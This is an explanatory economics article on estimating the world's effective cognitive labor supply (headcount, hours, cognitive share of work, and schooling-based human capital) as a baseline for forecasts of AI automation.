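# Measuring the World's Effective Cognitive Labor Supply for AI Automation Forecasts

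## What effective cognitive labor is and why forecasts need it

Effective cognitive labor supply is the mental work that people actually do in an economy in a year, adjusted for how productive each hour is. Economists have measured parts of it for decades under other names, mostly to explain why some countries are richer than others. Forecasters of AI's economic effects now want the figure too, because a claim that AI will equal, replace or double human mental work means little without an estimate of how much of that work people do.

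Li and Bye (2026) estimated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work on their own) on today's most capable models. They wrote that these agents could easily work more total hours than all US knowledge workers do now. *Economic impact of AI*, from Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, gives the range as 33 to 171 million agents running at once. Comparing hours is sensible, but it doesn't show how much an AI agent or a human worker produces in each hour.

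Counting the labor force is the obvious way to measure the world's labor supply, but it treats a surgeon in Osaka and a subsistence farmer in Chad as one unit each. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and growth, by default starts its simulations with a labor force of 3.6 billion people. According to the World Bank's *The Human Capital Index+ 2026* (2026), output per hour worked in 2023 was more than 30 times as high in the ten most productive countries as in the ten least productive. The Bank attributes up to two-thirds of income gaps between countries to differences in human capital.

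### The basic terms

Human capital is the knowledge, skills and health that make a person's work productive. It is a stock, measured at a point in time, while labor supply is a flow, measured over a period, usually a year. A trained accountant who cannot find work adds to the stock but not to the flow. The distinction also matters for AI, because converting a count of agents running at one moment into yearly hours requires knowing how long each one runs.

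Cognitive work covers tasks whose main input is thinking, reading, writing, calculating, deciding or communicating. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses "task" to mean a type of work, such as reviewing contracts; one contract review is an instance of that task. Most jobs mix cognitive and physical tasks, so counting jobs gives a different total from counting tasks. Korinek and colleagues count jobs, and they class management, professional, sales and office occupations as cognitive. These occupations employed 62.4 percent of US workers in 2025. This classification counts nurses but not nursing aides as cognitive workers, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that any two-way split is a simplification.

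Efficiency units express an hour of anyone's work as hours of a reference worker's time. If the reference worker reviews four contracts an hour and a colleague reviews two to the same standard, the colleague's hour is worth half an efficiency unit. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), a person of type h, either cognitive or manual, works l_h units of time and produces l_h × z_h units of effective labor, where z_h is productivity. The model totals the two types separately. It assumes that AI complements manual labor more than cognitive labor, while older capital such as machines and buildings complements cognitive labor more. A single total of efficiency units would hide that difference, so forecasts of AI automation need a measure of cognitive labor, not just of all labor.

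The human baseline is the amount of human labor to which a forecaster compares AI's contribution. Forecasters can measure it in workers, hours, efficiency units or dollars of pay. Two forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about its impact because they chose different baselines.

### Labor in a production function

A production function is a rule that turns inputs into output: so many machines and so much work go in, and so much product comes out. A common version is

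Y = A K^α (hL)^(1−α)

Y is annual output, or GDP for a country. K is the stock of physical capital, such as machines and buildings. L is the quantity of labor, in workers or hours, and h is human capital per unit of labor, so hL is labor in efficiency units. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one percent. In competitive markets, α is also the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital, and the remaining 1−α, called the labor share, goes to workers. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which includes everything that raises output other than the measured inputs, such as better technology and better courts.

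Korinek and colleagues take the US labor share to be 60 percent, which would make α 0.4. Doubling hL then multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, whether the workforce doubled or everyone became twice as productive. If two economies have the same A, capital and number of workers, but h is three times as high in one of them, that economy's output is 3^0.6, or about 1.93, times as large. An analyst who counts workers and leaves out h would attribute the whole gap to A, mistaking higher skill for better technology.

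AI modelers change the labor term in different ways. In *GATE*, Epoch AI replaces hL with a bundle of tasks, which people perform alone until AI can share the work through "digital workers", meaning amounts of computation that do as much of a task as one person. *GATE* counts the people in that bundle by headcount, without h. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) assume that every machine needs an operator, human or AI, so output depends on physical capital and on a cognitive input that combines human cognitive work with AI. Their results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between human cognitive work and AI, which measures how easily one can replace the other; below 1 the two are complements. If AI stays a complement to human thought and grows faster than it, Growiec and colleagues expect AI's share of income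 to shrink toward zero, because the human input is the scarce one. If AI becomes a substitute, they expect the labor share to fall steeply.

### Six factors

The human side of all these models comes down to one identity:

effective cognitive labor = people × share employed × hours per worker × cognitive share × quality per hour × share of capacity used

Multiplying the number of people by the yearly hours per person gives total hours per year. The other four factors have no units, so the result is a yearly total in hours of the reference worker.

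| Factor | What it holds | Data that feed it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Population of working age | Census-based series from the United Nations and the World Bank |
| Share employed | Fraction of those people in work | Household labor force surveys, which the International Labour Organization harmonizes |
| Hours per worker | Average hours in a year | The same surveys, and employers' records |
| Cognitive share | Fraction of hours on cognitive tasks | Counts of workers by occupation, joined to descriptions of what each occupation does |
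| Quality per hour | Output of an hour relative to the reference worker's | Years of schooling, test scores, health, work experience, pay |
| Share of capacity used | Fraction of that ability the workplace and country let people apply | No direct series; proxies such as regulation, infrastructure and management quality |

The last row is the weakest. Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, distinguishes having a capability from being in a position to use it, and represents the second partly by an International Monetary Fund score for regulation and ethics. Shin acknowledges that this score does not directly measure management quality, the redesign of work or who holds decision rights, which plausibly matter more.

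Actual supply uses observed employment and utilization. Potential supply is what the identity would yield if everyone able and willing to work had a job and could fully apply what they know. Actual supply is the right comparison when a forecast concerns AI taking over work that people now do. If AI instead gives an underused engineer the tools or customers she lacked, the relevant quantity is the gap between actual and potential supply.

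The World Bank's Human Capital Index Plus (HCI+) scores the human capital that a child born today can expect to build by age 65 under present conditions in her country. Because it describes future workers, a country that improved its schools quickly will score much higher than its current workers' human capital would justify. Shin weights each country's population by the index but warns that the result is not a literal count of fully productive people.

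Each influence should also enter the product only once. HCI+ already includes employment, so multiplying it by the share employed counts joblessness twice. Double counting is harder to avoid with wages, because an hourly wage reflects a worker's skill, the machines she works with and how well her employer uses her. Estimating quality per hour from wages therefore puts part of the sixth factor into the fifth, and applying the full discount for unused capacity would count that part twice.

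Population weighted by HCI+ productivity tracks national output much more closely than a head count does. Shin compared both measures against the 2024 total output of 144 countries. Population alone accounted for 62 percent of the variation, and the weighted measure accounted for 85 percent. Some of that fit runs from output to human capital, because rich countries can afford better schools and clinics. HCI+ also adds less to explanations of GDP per person. Capital per person alone accounts for about 91 percent of the variation, and adding HCI+ raises that only to about 93 percent.

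An efficiency unit assumes that one percent more quality is worth exactly one percent more people. When Shin estimated the weights from data instead, one percent more population was associated with 0.95 percent more output and one percent more human capital with 1.56 percent more, a statistically significant difference. This doesn't show that skill matters half again as much as headcount, because the regression left out physical capital, which tends to be plentiful where people are well educated.

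### Countries A and B

Two invented countries make the arithmetic easier to follow. Each has 100 workers, and they differ in everything else.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 100 |
| Hours per worker per year | 1,700 | 2,100 |
| Cognitive share of hours | 60% | 25% |
| Average years of schooling | 13 | 7 |
| Average test score, on a common international scale | 520 | 380 |
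| Average pay per hour | $30 | $3 |

Countries A and B have the same head count. B works more hours, 210,000 a year against 170,000, but A works almost twice as many cognitive hours, 102,000 against 52,500. The table does not include the fifth factor, only three competing proxies for it. Years of schooling differ between the countries by less than two to one and pay by ten to one, while test scores have no natural conversion into output.

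### What a baseline does in a forecast

Forecasters use a human baseline to measure AI's relative size, and to estimate both the share of output open to automation and the limit set by the work AI cannot do.

Dividing an amount of AI labor by the baseline expresses it as a fraction of human work. Suppose AI supplies 51,000 hours of cognitive work a year, each as good as an hour from the reference worker. That is half of A's cognitive hours and 97 percent of B's. If an hour in B is worth half a reference hour, B's supply falls to 26,250 efficiency units, and the same AI equals nearly twice the country's human cognitive labor.

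The size of the labor supply can also determine the date a forecast gives for full automation of cognitive work. A worked example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses 10^14 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per human hour of cognitive work and a labor supply of 10^9 hours a year, about half a million full-time workers. Computers can cover all the cognitive work once they perform 10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 FLOP a year, which in the example takes about 11.5 years. A labor supply a thousand times larger would require a thousand times as much computing power, or about ten more doublings.

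The baseline needs no head count when it is expressed as a share. Korinek and colleagues approximate the rise in TFP by multiplying the labor share, the fraction of labor's tasks that AI affects, the fraction of instances of those tasks performed with AI, and the saving on each instance. Their middle scenario for 2030 gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, about 3 percent. The affected fraction cannot exceed the cognitive share, which they set at 62.4 percent.

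That ceiling is a share of employees, although the formula weights tasks by pay. The two shares are equal in the model, where all workers start on the same wage. In the US economy, however, managers and professionals earn more than average, so cognitive work probably accounts for a larger share of pay than of jobs.

The formula's result depends heavily on this factor. In the middle scenario, AI affects just under half of all cognitive work. If the two invented countries have the same labor share, adoption and savings, the formula gives a TFP increase of about 3.1 percent in A and 1.3 percent in B.

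The baseline is a limit when tasks are complements. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that people still do "weak links". Jones's example is that computers invert matrices very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, and Epoch AI's default in *GATE* implies a value of about 0.6.

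Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, AI supplies unlimited cognitive work but no physical work, and all workers can move to physical tasks. If AI takes over a fraction f of tasks, the combined labor input can then grow by a factor of at most 1/(1−f)². That limit is 6.25 for country A, where f is 0.6, and 1.78 for country B, where f is 0.25. With capital held fixed and a labor share of 60 percent, output could at most triple in A and rise by about 41 percent in B, no matter how many chips either country bought.

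These ceilings are generous because they assume workers can change occupation overnight. If no workers move, the factors drop to 2.5 and 1.33. The ceilings also depend on the elasticity. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and above 1 the ceiling disappears because enough AI on some tasks can make up for a shortage of people on the rest.

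## Counting people, hours and cognitive tasks

Governments regularly survey the number of people, the share of them in work and their hours. Nobody directly surveys the share of those hours spent on cognitive tasks for the whole world, and estimates of it differ far more than estimates of the other three.

### People and jobs

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, defines the working-age population as everyone aged 15 or over. According to Our World in Data's *Work and Employment*, the ILO counts a person as employed if they did at least one hour of work for pay or profit in the survey week. People are unemployed if they have no job, have recently looked for one and could start soon. The labor force is the employed plus the unemployed. It excludes students, retirees and unpaid caregivers, as well as people who want a job but have given up looking.

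Under the one-hour threshold, a retired teacher who tutors for one hour a week adds as much to the employment count as a lawyer who works sixty.

In *Strengthening the Foundations*, ILO director-general Houngbo (2026) put informal employment at 2.1 billion people, nearly 58 percent of the world's workers, which implies that about 3.6 billion people have jobs. With unemployment at 4.9 percent, the labor force is about 3.8 billion, including nearly 190 million unemployed. The default labor force of 3.6 billion in Epoch AI's *GATE* therefore matches the number of people with jobs and leaves out the unemployed, whom statisticians count as part of the labor force.

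In *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026), Amory Gethin and Emmanuel Saez assembled almost every labor force survey ever taken, covering 160 countries and 97 percent of the world's population, and found that 59 percent of adults are employed. If 3.6 billion workers are 59 percent of adults, there are about 6.1 billion adults. The ILO's participation rate, which Houngbo expects to fall to 60.5 percent by 2027, implies a figure closer to 6.3 billion. This 3 percent gap is small compared with the uncertainties later in the calculation.

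Unemployment understates how much more labor people would supply if they could. The ILO's broader measure, the jobs gap, also includes people who want work but do not meet the strict job-search test. Houngbo puts it at 408 million for 2026. If all of them found jobs with average hours, world employment would rise by about 11 percent. The jobs gap still leaves out underemployed people, such as a part-time bookkeeper who wants full-time work, because they already have jobs.

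### Hours

People with jobs work 43 hours a week on average, according to Gethin and Saez. *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the same research, gives an average of 24.5 hours across all adults, employed or not. The employment rate is 71 percent for men and 47 percent for women, and women account for 35 percent of the world's market hours.

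Turning weekly hours into annual hours requires an assumption about holidays and sick leave. In *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2016) dealt with this by building a core group of 48 countries whose surveys ran through the whole calendar year and asked about actual hours worked in all jobs in the week before the interview. Weeks of leave already lower these averages, so multiplying them by 52 gives annual hours. Gethin and Saez used a much wider set of surveys, probably including some that covered only part of the year, so multiplying their figures by 52 gives a rougher estimate.

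With that caveat, the world total can be calculated in two ways:

- 3.6 billion workers × 43 hours × 52 weeks ≈ 8.0 trillion hours a year
- 6.1 billion adults × 24.5 hours × 52 weeks ≈ 7.8 trillion hours a year

The two differ slightly, since 59 percent of 43 hours is 25.4, not 24.5. Rounding and differences between the sources can explain the gap, but it is still a reason to take the employment rate and the hours per worker from the same dataset.

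Researchers disagree more about how hours vary with national income. Bick and colleagues found that adults worked 28.5 hours a week in the poorest third of countries, about 50 percent more than the 18.9 hours in the richest third. NBER's summary of Gethin and Saez gives 23 hours in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income ones, so adults in low-income countries worked only 15 percent more than those in high-income ones. *Global Working Hours*, the working paper behind that summary, described hours per adult in its abstract as slightly bell-shaped, rising and then falling with income. In an abstract for a 2026 seminar on the same paper, Gethin wrote that they decline slightly. Both abstracts describe the relationship with development as weak.

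Bick and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the gap between rich and poor countries to employment rates, while Gethin and Saez attribute their bell shape to hours per worker. Some of this difference probably comes from the samples, since most of Bick and colleagues' data date from around 2005 and their core group has less than a third as many countries as Gethin and Saez's. I would not expect a forecaster to get a reliable figure for a poor country from either paper without checking the national survey.

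Older databases of working hours are worse. Bick and colleagues examined the Conference Board's Total Economy Database, which also supplies hours data to the widely used Penn World Table. Its compilers had interpolated or extrapolated 89 of its 304 yearly observations for countries in the poorest third. Most of the rest came from the Asian Productivity Organization, and only 42 of those, from four countries, used any original information about hours.

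Hours also differ by type of work. According to NBER's summary, agricultural workers work around 40 hours a week at every level of development, while manufacturing and market-service workers in middle-income countries average around 50. Multiplying the number of cognitive workers in a middle-income country by its national average hours probably understates their labor, because the average includes farmers.

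### Two ways to count cognitive work

Analysts using the occupation method sort jobs into cognitive and other, then count every hour in a cognitive job as cognitive. Korinek and colleagues use this method to classify 62.4 percent of US employment as cognitive. They include twelve of the 22 major civilian groups in the US occupational classification: management, business and finance, computing, engineering, science, social service, law, education, arts and media, healthcare practitioners, sales, and office support. The other ten include construction, production, transportation, food service, farming and protective service.

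The sorting is quick and reproducible, but it gives odd results for some jobs. The US classification lists airline pilots and air traffic controllers under transportation, so their hours count as non-cognitive, while all of cashiers' hours count as cognitive because cashiers are listed under sales.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists and other forecasters published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, puts "white-collar" roles, meaning business and analytical ones, at 20.4 percent of the US labor force in 2025. That is a third of Korinek and colleagues' share for the same country and year. Much of the difference comes from teachers, nurses and shop staff, whom Karger and colleagues put in a separate category for care and service work.

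Analysts using the task method split each job instead:

cognitive share = sum over jobs of (job's share of hours × fraction of its hours spent on cognitive tasks)

The occupation method is the special case in which that fraction is always 1 or 0. Suppose, for illustration, that Americans in the twelve cognitive groups spend 80 percent of their hours on cognitive tasks and everyone else spends 20 percent. The US share becomes 0.624 × 0.8 + 0.376 × 0.2 = 0.574, or 57 percent. This is close to the occupation method's 62 percent because the physical work in office and hospital jobs roughly offsets the cognitive work in manual ones.

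They don't cancel in a poor country. If only 15 percent of workers hold cognitive jobs, the same fractions give 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29, almost double the occupation count. Most of the cognitive hours there would come from workers the occupation method leaves out.

In the invented countries A and B, the cognitive shares of 60 and 25 percent are shares of hours, as in the task method. The ratio of A to B is 1 by head count, 0.81 by total hours and 1.94 by cognitive hours (102,000 in A against 52,500 in B). If the 80 and 20 percent fractions hold in both countries, two-thirds of A's workers and about 8 percent of B's have cognitive jobs. Counting by occupation would then give A about 113,000 cognitive hours and B 17,500, a ratio of 6.5. Switching from the task method to the occupation method therefore changes the ratio more than switching from a head count to total hours does.

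### The same job in different countries

The 80 and 20 percent fractions are unlikely to be the same everywhere, and job titles cannot show how they differ. In *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work*, Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2019) used surveys of what workers in 47 countries did on the job to build separate measures of analytical, interpersonal, routine cognitive and manual work.

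Lewandowski, Park and Schotte (2022), in *Global Divergence in the De-Routinization of Jobs*, extended the approach to 87 countries with more than 2.5 billion workers, about 75 percent of world employment. They used regression models to predict what each occupation involves in each country. They found that occupations are more routine-intensive in low- and middle-income economies than in high-income ones, and attributed this to lower use of technology. If analysts assume that occupations are identical everywhere, poorer countries appear to have become the main suppliers of non-routine work, which the researchers consider implausible.

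Routine work can still be cognitive, however, as when a clerk copies figures into a ledger by hand. The findings are good evidence that an accountant's job in a poor country involves less analysis and judgment than the same job in a rich one, but weaker evidence that it involves fewer cognitive hours. A forecaster interested in AI may care about both, since routine cognitive tasks are often easier to automate.

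Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, cover more countries but measure something else. They took 18,797 task descriptions from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what occupations involve, and had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judge each task in 124 countries. The result is 2.33 million labels. Each task gets an exposure level from 0 to 3:

| Level | Meaning |
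|---|---|
| 0 | No credible way to automate the core of the task |
| 1 | Technology may assist but does not materially reduce human work |
| 2 | Technology can take over a meaningful part, with people still central |
| 3 | Technology can take over a large part or nearly all of it |

Garg and colleagues count a task as exposed if it is at level 2 or 3. The exposed share ranges from 3.3 percent of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China.

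These percentages do not measure cognitive content. The Atlas covers every kind of automation, so a physical task such as welding counts as exposed if a robot can do it. A nurse's diagnosis in South Sudan is cognitive whether or not the clinic has the records and connections to automate it. In low-income countries, more than half of exposed tasks would be automated mainly by rule-based software, not AI. The country figures are also shares of a fixed list of US tasks, not of hours, and the list includes many tasks that few people in South Sudan perform.

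The Atlas is more useful as a warning against applying American scores to other countries. In the October 2026 version, Garg and colleagues found that 43.2 percent of task-country pairs in low-income economies were exposed by the US standard but not under local conditions, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income economies. The labels come from a language model, which could repeat misconceptions from its training texts, but they pass some outside tests. In 11 of 12 countries whose data the researchers had held back, scores adjusted for each country predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed industry scores did.

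Forecasters should distinguish the cognitive share, which determines how much mental work a country does, from exposure, which determines how much of its work technology could feasibly take over.

### Work that the counts miss

National accounts, and the hours data that follow them, exclude most services that people provide for their own households. Gethin and Saez count unpaid farm work but not cleaning, cooking or caring for relatives. The world total therefore includes an hour of paid tutoring but not an hour a parent spends helping with homework. It also omits the mental work of planning a household's budget, meals and medical appointments.

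The boundary also distorts comparisons over time. Average hours among Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, were about 30 a week in 1900 and are about the same now, according to Gethin and Saez. Over that period, men's hours fell and women's paid hours rose. Some of the added hours replaced childcare and other work that women had done at home without pay, so measured labor supply rose by more than total work did.

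Employment statistics include informal work. Our World in Data illustrates the definition with a man who cleans windshields at a Bogotá intersection for whatever coins drivers offer. The statistics do not, however, record the mental part of such work. A street trader sets prices, extends credit, remembers who owes what and judges whom to trust, but the occupation method counts all of that trader's hours as either cognitive or non-cognitive.

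Manual jobs in the formal economy raise the same problem. An electrician tracing a fault spends much of the visit reasoning, and a farmer's decision about when to plant can matter more than the physical work of planting. If thinking takes up an illustrative 20 percent of hours in non-cognitive occupations, it accounts for 7.5 percent of all US working hours.

### A range for the world

No source here gives a cognitive share for the whole world, so any total rests on assumptions. The table below divides 3.6 billion workers by national income into three groups of rounded size and assumes a low, middle and high cognitive share for each. The group sizes are also assumptions.

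| Country group | Workers | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 0.6 billion | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| Upper-middle-income | 1.3 billion | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Lower-middle- and low-income | 1.7 billion | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Cognitive worker-years | | 0.80 billion | 1.16 billion | 1.49 billion |

The middle estimate is 0.6 × 0.60 + 1.3 × 0.35 + 1.7 × 0.20 = 1.16 billion worker-years, or 32 percent of world employment. The low column is close to what an occupation count might find in countries with few office jobs. The high column includes more of the thinking done in farming, trade and manual work. Applying the US share of 62.4 percent to all workers would give 2.2 billion, which is too high for a world in which hundreds of millions of people farm.

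At 43 hours a week for 52 weeks, the range is 1.8 to 3.3 trillion cognitive hours a year, with a middle value of 2.6 trillion. This conversion probably overstates the hours of workers in rich countries, who work shorter weeks than the world average.

The highest estimate is almost twice the lowest, and nearly all of that spread comes from the cognitive share. A factor of two matters little for some forecasts. In the earlier example, where computing power grows until it covers all cognitive work, doubling the labor supply delays that point by the time computing power takes to double once. In a forecast of how many workers AI might displace, the same factor changes the figure from 800 million people to 1.5 billion.

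### The count without AI

Forecasting AI's effect requires a baseline estimate of human labor without AI. Population is the most predictable part of that baseline. The United Nations' 2024 projections show world population growing from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 9.7 billion in 2050 and peaking at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If four-fifths of people in 2050 are 15 or older, there will be about 7.8 billion adults, 27 percent more than now.

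Average hours per adult will probably fall as the population ages, because older people work less. NBER's summary gives 30.6 hours a week for adults aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, and 11 hours for those over 60. If ageing moves 8 percent of the world's adults from the younger group to the older one by 2050, average hours fall by 0.08 × 19.6 ≈ 1.6 a week, from 24.5 to 22.9, and total hours grow by about 19 percent instead of 27.

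Policy could reduce working hours further. Gethin and Saez found that hours among the young and the old fall as school attendance and public pensions expand, and that national income adds no predictive power once they account for both. Older people will therefore probably work less in poor countries that build pension systems, even if incomes grow slowly.

Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast the U.S. labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6 percent in January 2025.

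| Forecast for the US | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' overall forecast | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Economists, if AI progress is slow | 61.5% | 59.2% |

The overall forecast is the wrong baseline for measuring AI's effect because the economists had already allowed for AI in it. Subtracting AI's displacement from 58.3 percent would count part of that displacement twice. The slow-progress forecast is a better baseline, but it also assumes some AI progress. In that scenario, AI systems can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.

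The US Congressional Budget Office expects labor force participation to average 62.1 percent from 2046 to 2050, 2.9 points above the economists' slow-progress forecast. That gap is about three times the 0.9-point difference between the economists' two forecasts for 2050, and it equals nearly 8 million of the roughly 270 million American adults outside the military and institutions. Disagreement about ageing and other ordinary trends can therefore affect the baseline more than the typical economist's adjustment for AI does.

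Shocks unrelated to AI can also change the count within a year or two. The ILO's *Employment and Social Trends* (2026) estimates that world working hours would fall by 1.1 percent in 2027, equivalent to 38 million full-time jobs, if oil prices were about 50 percent above their early 2026 level. A forecaster who compared 2027 employment with an earlier trend could mistake such a loss for an effect of AI.

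The cognitive share is the least certain part of the projection. Most population growth to 2050 will take place in Africa and South Asia, where the share is low. If all the added hours came from countries with a cognitive share of 20 percent, and shares elsewhere stayed constant, the world's cognitive hours would rise by only about 12 percent. If the world share instead rose from 32 to 40 percent as people moved from farms into offices, schools and clinics, cognitive hours would rise by nearly half. In the United States, where that shift is largely complete, economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect white-collar roles to grow only from 20.4 to 22 percent of the labor force by 2050.

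## Schooling: from years in class to skills learned

The totals so far count an hour of cognitive work by a trained engineer the same as an hour by a clerk who left school at twelve. Economists usually distinguish such workers by schooling. Most countries have decades of schooling data, and people with more schooling earn more almost everywhere, so economists can convert years in class into efficiency units.

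### The Mincer equation

The economist Jacob Mincer published the standard equation in 1974. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos (2025), in *Causal Returns to Education*, write it as

ln Y = α + βS + γ₁X + γ₂X² + ε

Y is a person's earnings, S is years of schooling, and X is potential work experience, usually age minus schooling minus six. The term ε covers everything else that affects pay. The coefficient β is the Mincer return, the percentage by which earnings rise with one more year of schooling. Researchers estimate it from household surveys by ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard way of fitting a line to data. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos report an average of 9.5 percent across 1,540 estimates from 165 economies. The average is 11.3 percent in low-income countries and 9.1 percent in high-income ones.

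If employers pay people in proportion to what an hour of their work produces, the ratio between two wages is also the ratio between two workers' efficiency units. Ignoring experience, human capital per worker is then

h = exp(r × S)

where r is the Mincer return and a worker with no schooling has h = 1. At 10 percent a year, country A's average worker, with 13 years, has h = 3.67. Country B's, with 7 years, has h = 2.01. The ratio is exp(0.10 × 6) = 1.82, so an hour of work in B is worth 0.55 of an hour in A. B's 52,500 cognitive hours shrink to about 28,800 when A's worker is the reference.

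Putting average years of schooling into the formula understates human capital in a country with unequal schooling, because each extra year adds more to h than the one before. Suppose half of B's workers never went to school and half have 14 years. The average is still 7 years, but average h is (1 + 4.06) / 2 = 2.53, 26 percent higher than the 2.01 the formula gives for 7 years.

### Attainment data and the Penn World Table

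The most widely used attainment figures come from Barro and Lee's *A New Data Set of Educational Attainment in the World, 1950-2010* (2010), which estimates schooling in 146 countries by sex and five-year age group, mainly from censuses. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses Barro and Lee's later updates, along with surveys, for its figures on the average years of formal education among adults aged 25 and over. The table converts the 2023 averages from UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025) into human capital in two ways.

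| Region | Mean years | h at 10% a year | h with Hall and Jones's returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 6.2 | 1.86 | 2.13 |
| South Asia | 6.8 | 1.97 | 2.27 |
| Arab States | 8.1 | 2.25 | 2.58 |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 8.3 | 2.29 | 2.61 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9.1 | 2.48 | 2.76 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 10.7 | 2.92 | 3.08 |
| OECD (mostly rich countries) | 12.3 | 3.42 | 3.43 |
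| World | 8.8 | 2.41 | 2.70 |

The last column uses the returns that Robert Hall and Charles Jones chose in *Why Do Some Countries Produce So Much More Output per Worker Than Others?* (1999). They applied 13.4 percent to each of the first four years of schooling, 10.1 percent to each of the next four and 6.8 percent to each year after the eighth. Because returns are highest for the early years, this schedule narrows the gap between rich and poor countries. The ratio of the OECD to sub-Saharan Africa falls from 1.84 to 1.61, and the ratio of A to B falls from 1.82 to 1.55.

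The Penn World Table, a database of countries' output, inputs and productivity, uses the same schedule to build its human capital index. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Penn World Table version 11.0* covers 185 countries up to 2023, but the University of Gothenburg's copy of the index, QoG's *Human Capital Index*, has values for only about 142. India's index was 2.28 in 2023, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Index of Human Capital per Person for India* on FRED. Under Hall and Jones's returns, that index implies 6.9 years of schooling, the same as UNDP's figure for India.

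The Indian series also shows why a forecaster should not read much into yearly changes. The index rose 0.4 percent in both 2021 and 2022, then 3.2 percent in 2023. The 2023 increase would require adults' average schooling to rise by about 0.3 years in twelve months, although only a few percent of adults enter or leave the population each year. A change in the underlying data is a more likely explanation.

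A more serious problem is that the schedule itself looks out of date. *Distributional Growth Accounting* (Gethin 2023) estimates returns separately for primary, secondary and tertiary education from surveys of 9.6 million people in 150 countries. The median country's return to a year of school rises from 5 percent in primary to 9 percent in secondary and 13 percent in tertiary. In sub-Saharan Africa, a primary year adds 6 percent to earnings and a tertiary year adds 22 percent. In India, a primary year adds barely 3 percent. If primary and secondary school each last six years, the median returns make A's worker 1.79 times as productive as B's, close to the result from a flat 10 percent. The Penn World Table therefore probably overstates the human capital of countries where most people have only a few years of school.

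### Do higher earnings mean higher productivity?

All of these figures assume that schooling causes the extra earnings and that the extra earnings reflect extra output. Neither is obvious. People who stay in school longer may be more able or have richer parents, and so would have earned more anyway.

Researchers test for this selection with natural experiments, in which a law or a building program gives some children more schooling for reasons unrelated to their ability. They use the law or program as an instrumental variable (IV), measuring only the change in earnings that comes with the extra schooling it caused. Duflo (2001) compared regions and age groups with different exposure to a large Indonesian school construction program and found returns of 6.8 to 10.6 percent per year of schooling.

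Natural experiments mostly give higher estimates of the return to schooling than ordinary regressions do, although they should give lower ones if selection inflated the ordinary estimates. Across 182 cases from 55 countries, Patrinos and Psacharopoulos found an average return of 7.0 percent with OLS and 9.7 percent with IV. In developing countries the averages were 8.1 and 12.6 percent. Gethin found an even larger gap, about 80 percent, in a smaller collection that gave priority to large expansions of schooling. OLS estimates are lower partly because people misreport their schooling. Laws and new schools also mostly affect children who would otherwise have left because of cost or distance, and these children may gain more than average.

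Publication bias is another possible reason, and it would make the high figures misleading. Clark and Nielsen (2026), in *The Returns to Education*, collected 79 estimates based on higher school-leaving ages or bans on child labor. The average return was 8.2 percent. Less precise studies reported larger returns, which suggests that imprecise studies with small results went unpublished. Nearly a quarter of the estimates were between 0 and 4 percent, so sampling error alone should have pushed some below zero, but very few were negative. Standard corrections lower the average to between 6.0 and 6.4 percent. After also allowing for the missing negative results, Clark and Nielsen put the true return at 0 to 3 percent.

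Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, responding to an earlier version, argue that large negative returns are implausible, so fewer negative studies are missing than the correction assumes. They also cite reviews of more than 700 recent studies with no zero or negative estimates. This point is weaker because many of those studies probably did not use natural experiments. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos also report a 1999 analysis by Ashenfelter and colleagues, who attributed about two-thirds of the gap between OLS and IV estimates to selective publication. Applying the 1999 correction to the averages above gives a return of 7.9 percent.

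| Return per year | Basis | A's hour relative to B's |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Clark and Nielsen, top of the corrected range | 1.20 |
| 7.0% | Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, OLS average | 1.52 |
| 9.7% | Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, IV average | 1.79 |
| 12.6% | Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, IV average in developing countries | 2.13 |

Even if Clark and Nielsen are right, the lowest row is a poor guide to the whole difference between A and B. School-leaving laws keep teenagers in class for an extra year or so, and many of them would rather have left. A small return to that year does not show that learning to read, write and calculate has a small return. Much of the difference in schooling among the world's workers is at that basic level.

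A separate objection is that employers may pay graduates more because a diploma signals that they were already clever and diligent. Schooling would then raise a person's pay without raising the country's output. Two studies that Patrinos and Psacharopoulos cite are evidence against a large signaling effect. Clark and Martorell (2014) found that a high school diploma by itself added little to wages, and Arteaga (2018) found that wages fell when students took fewer university courses.

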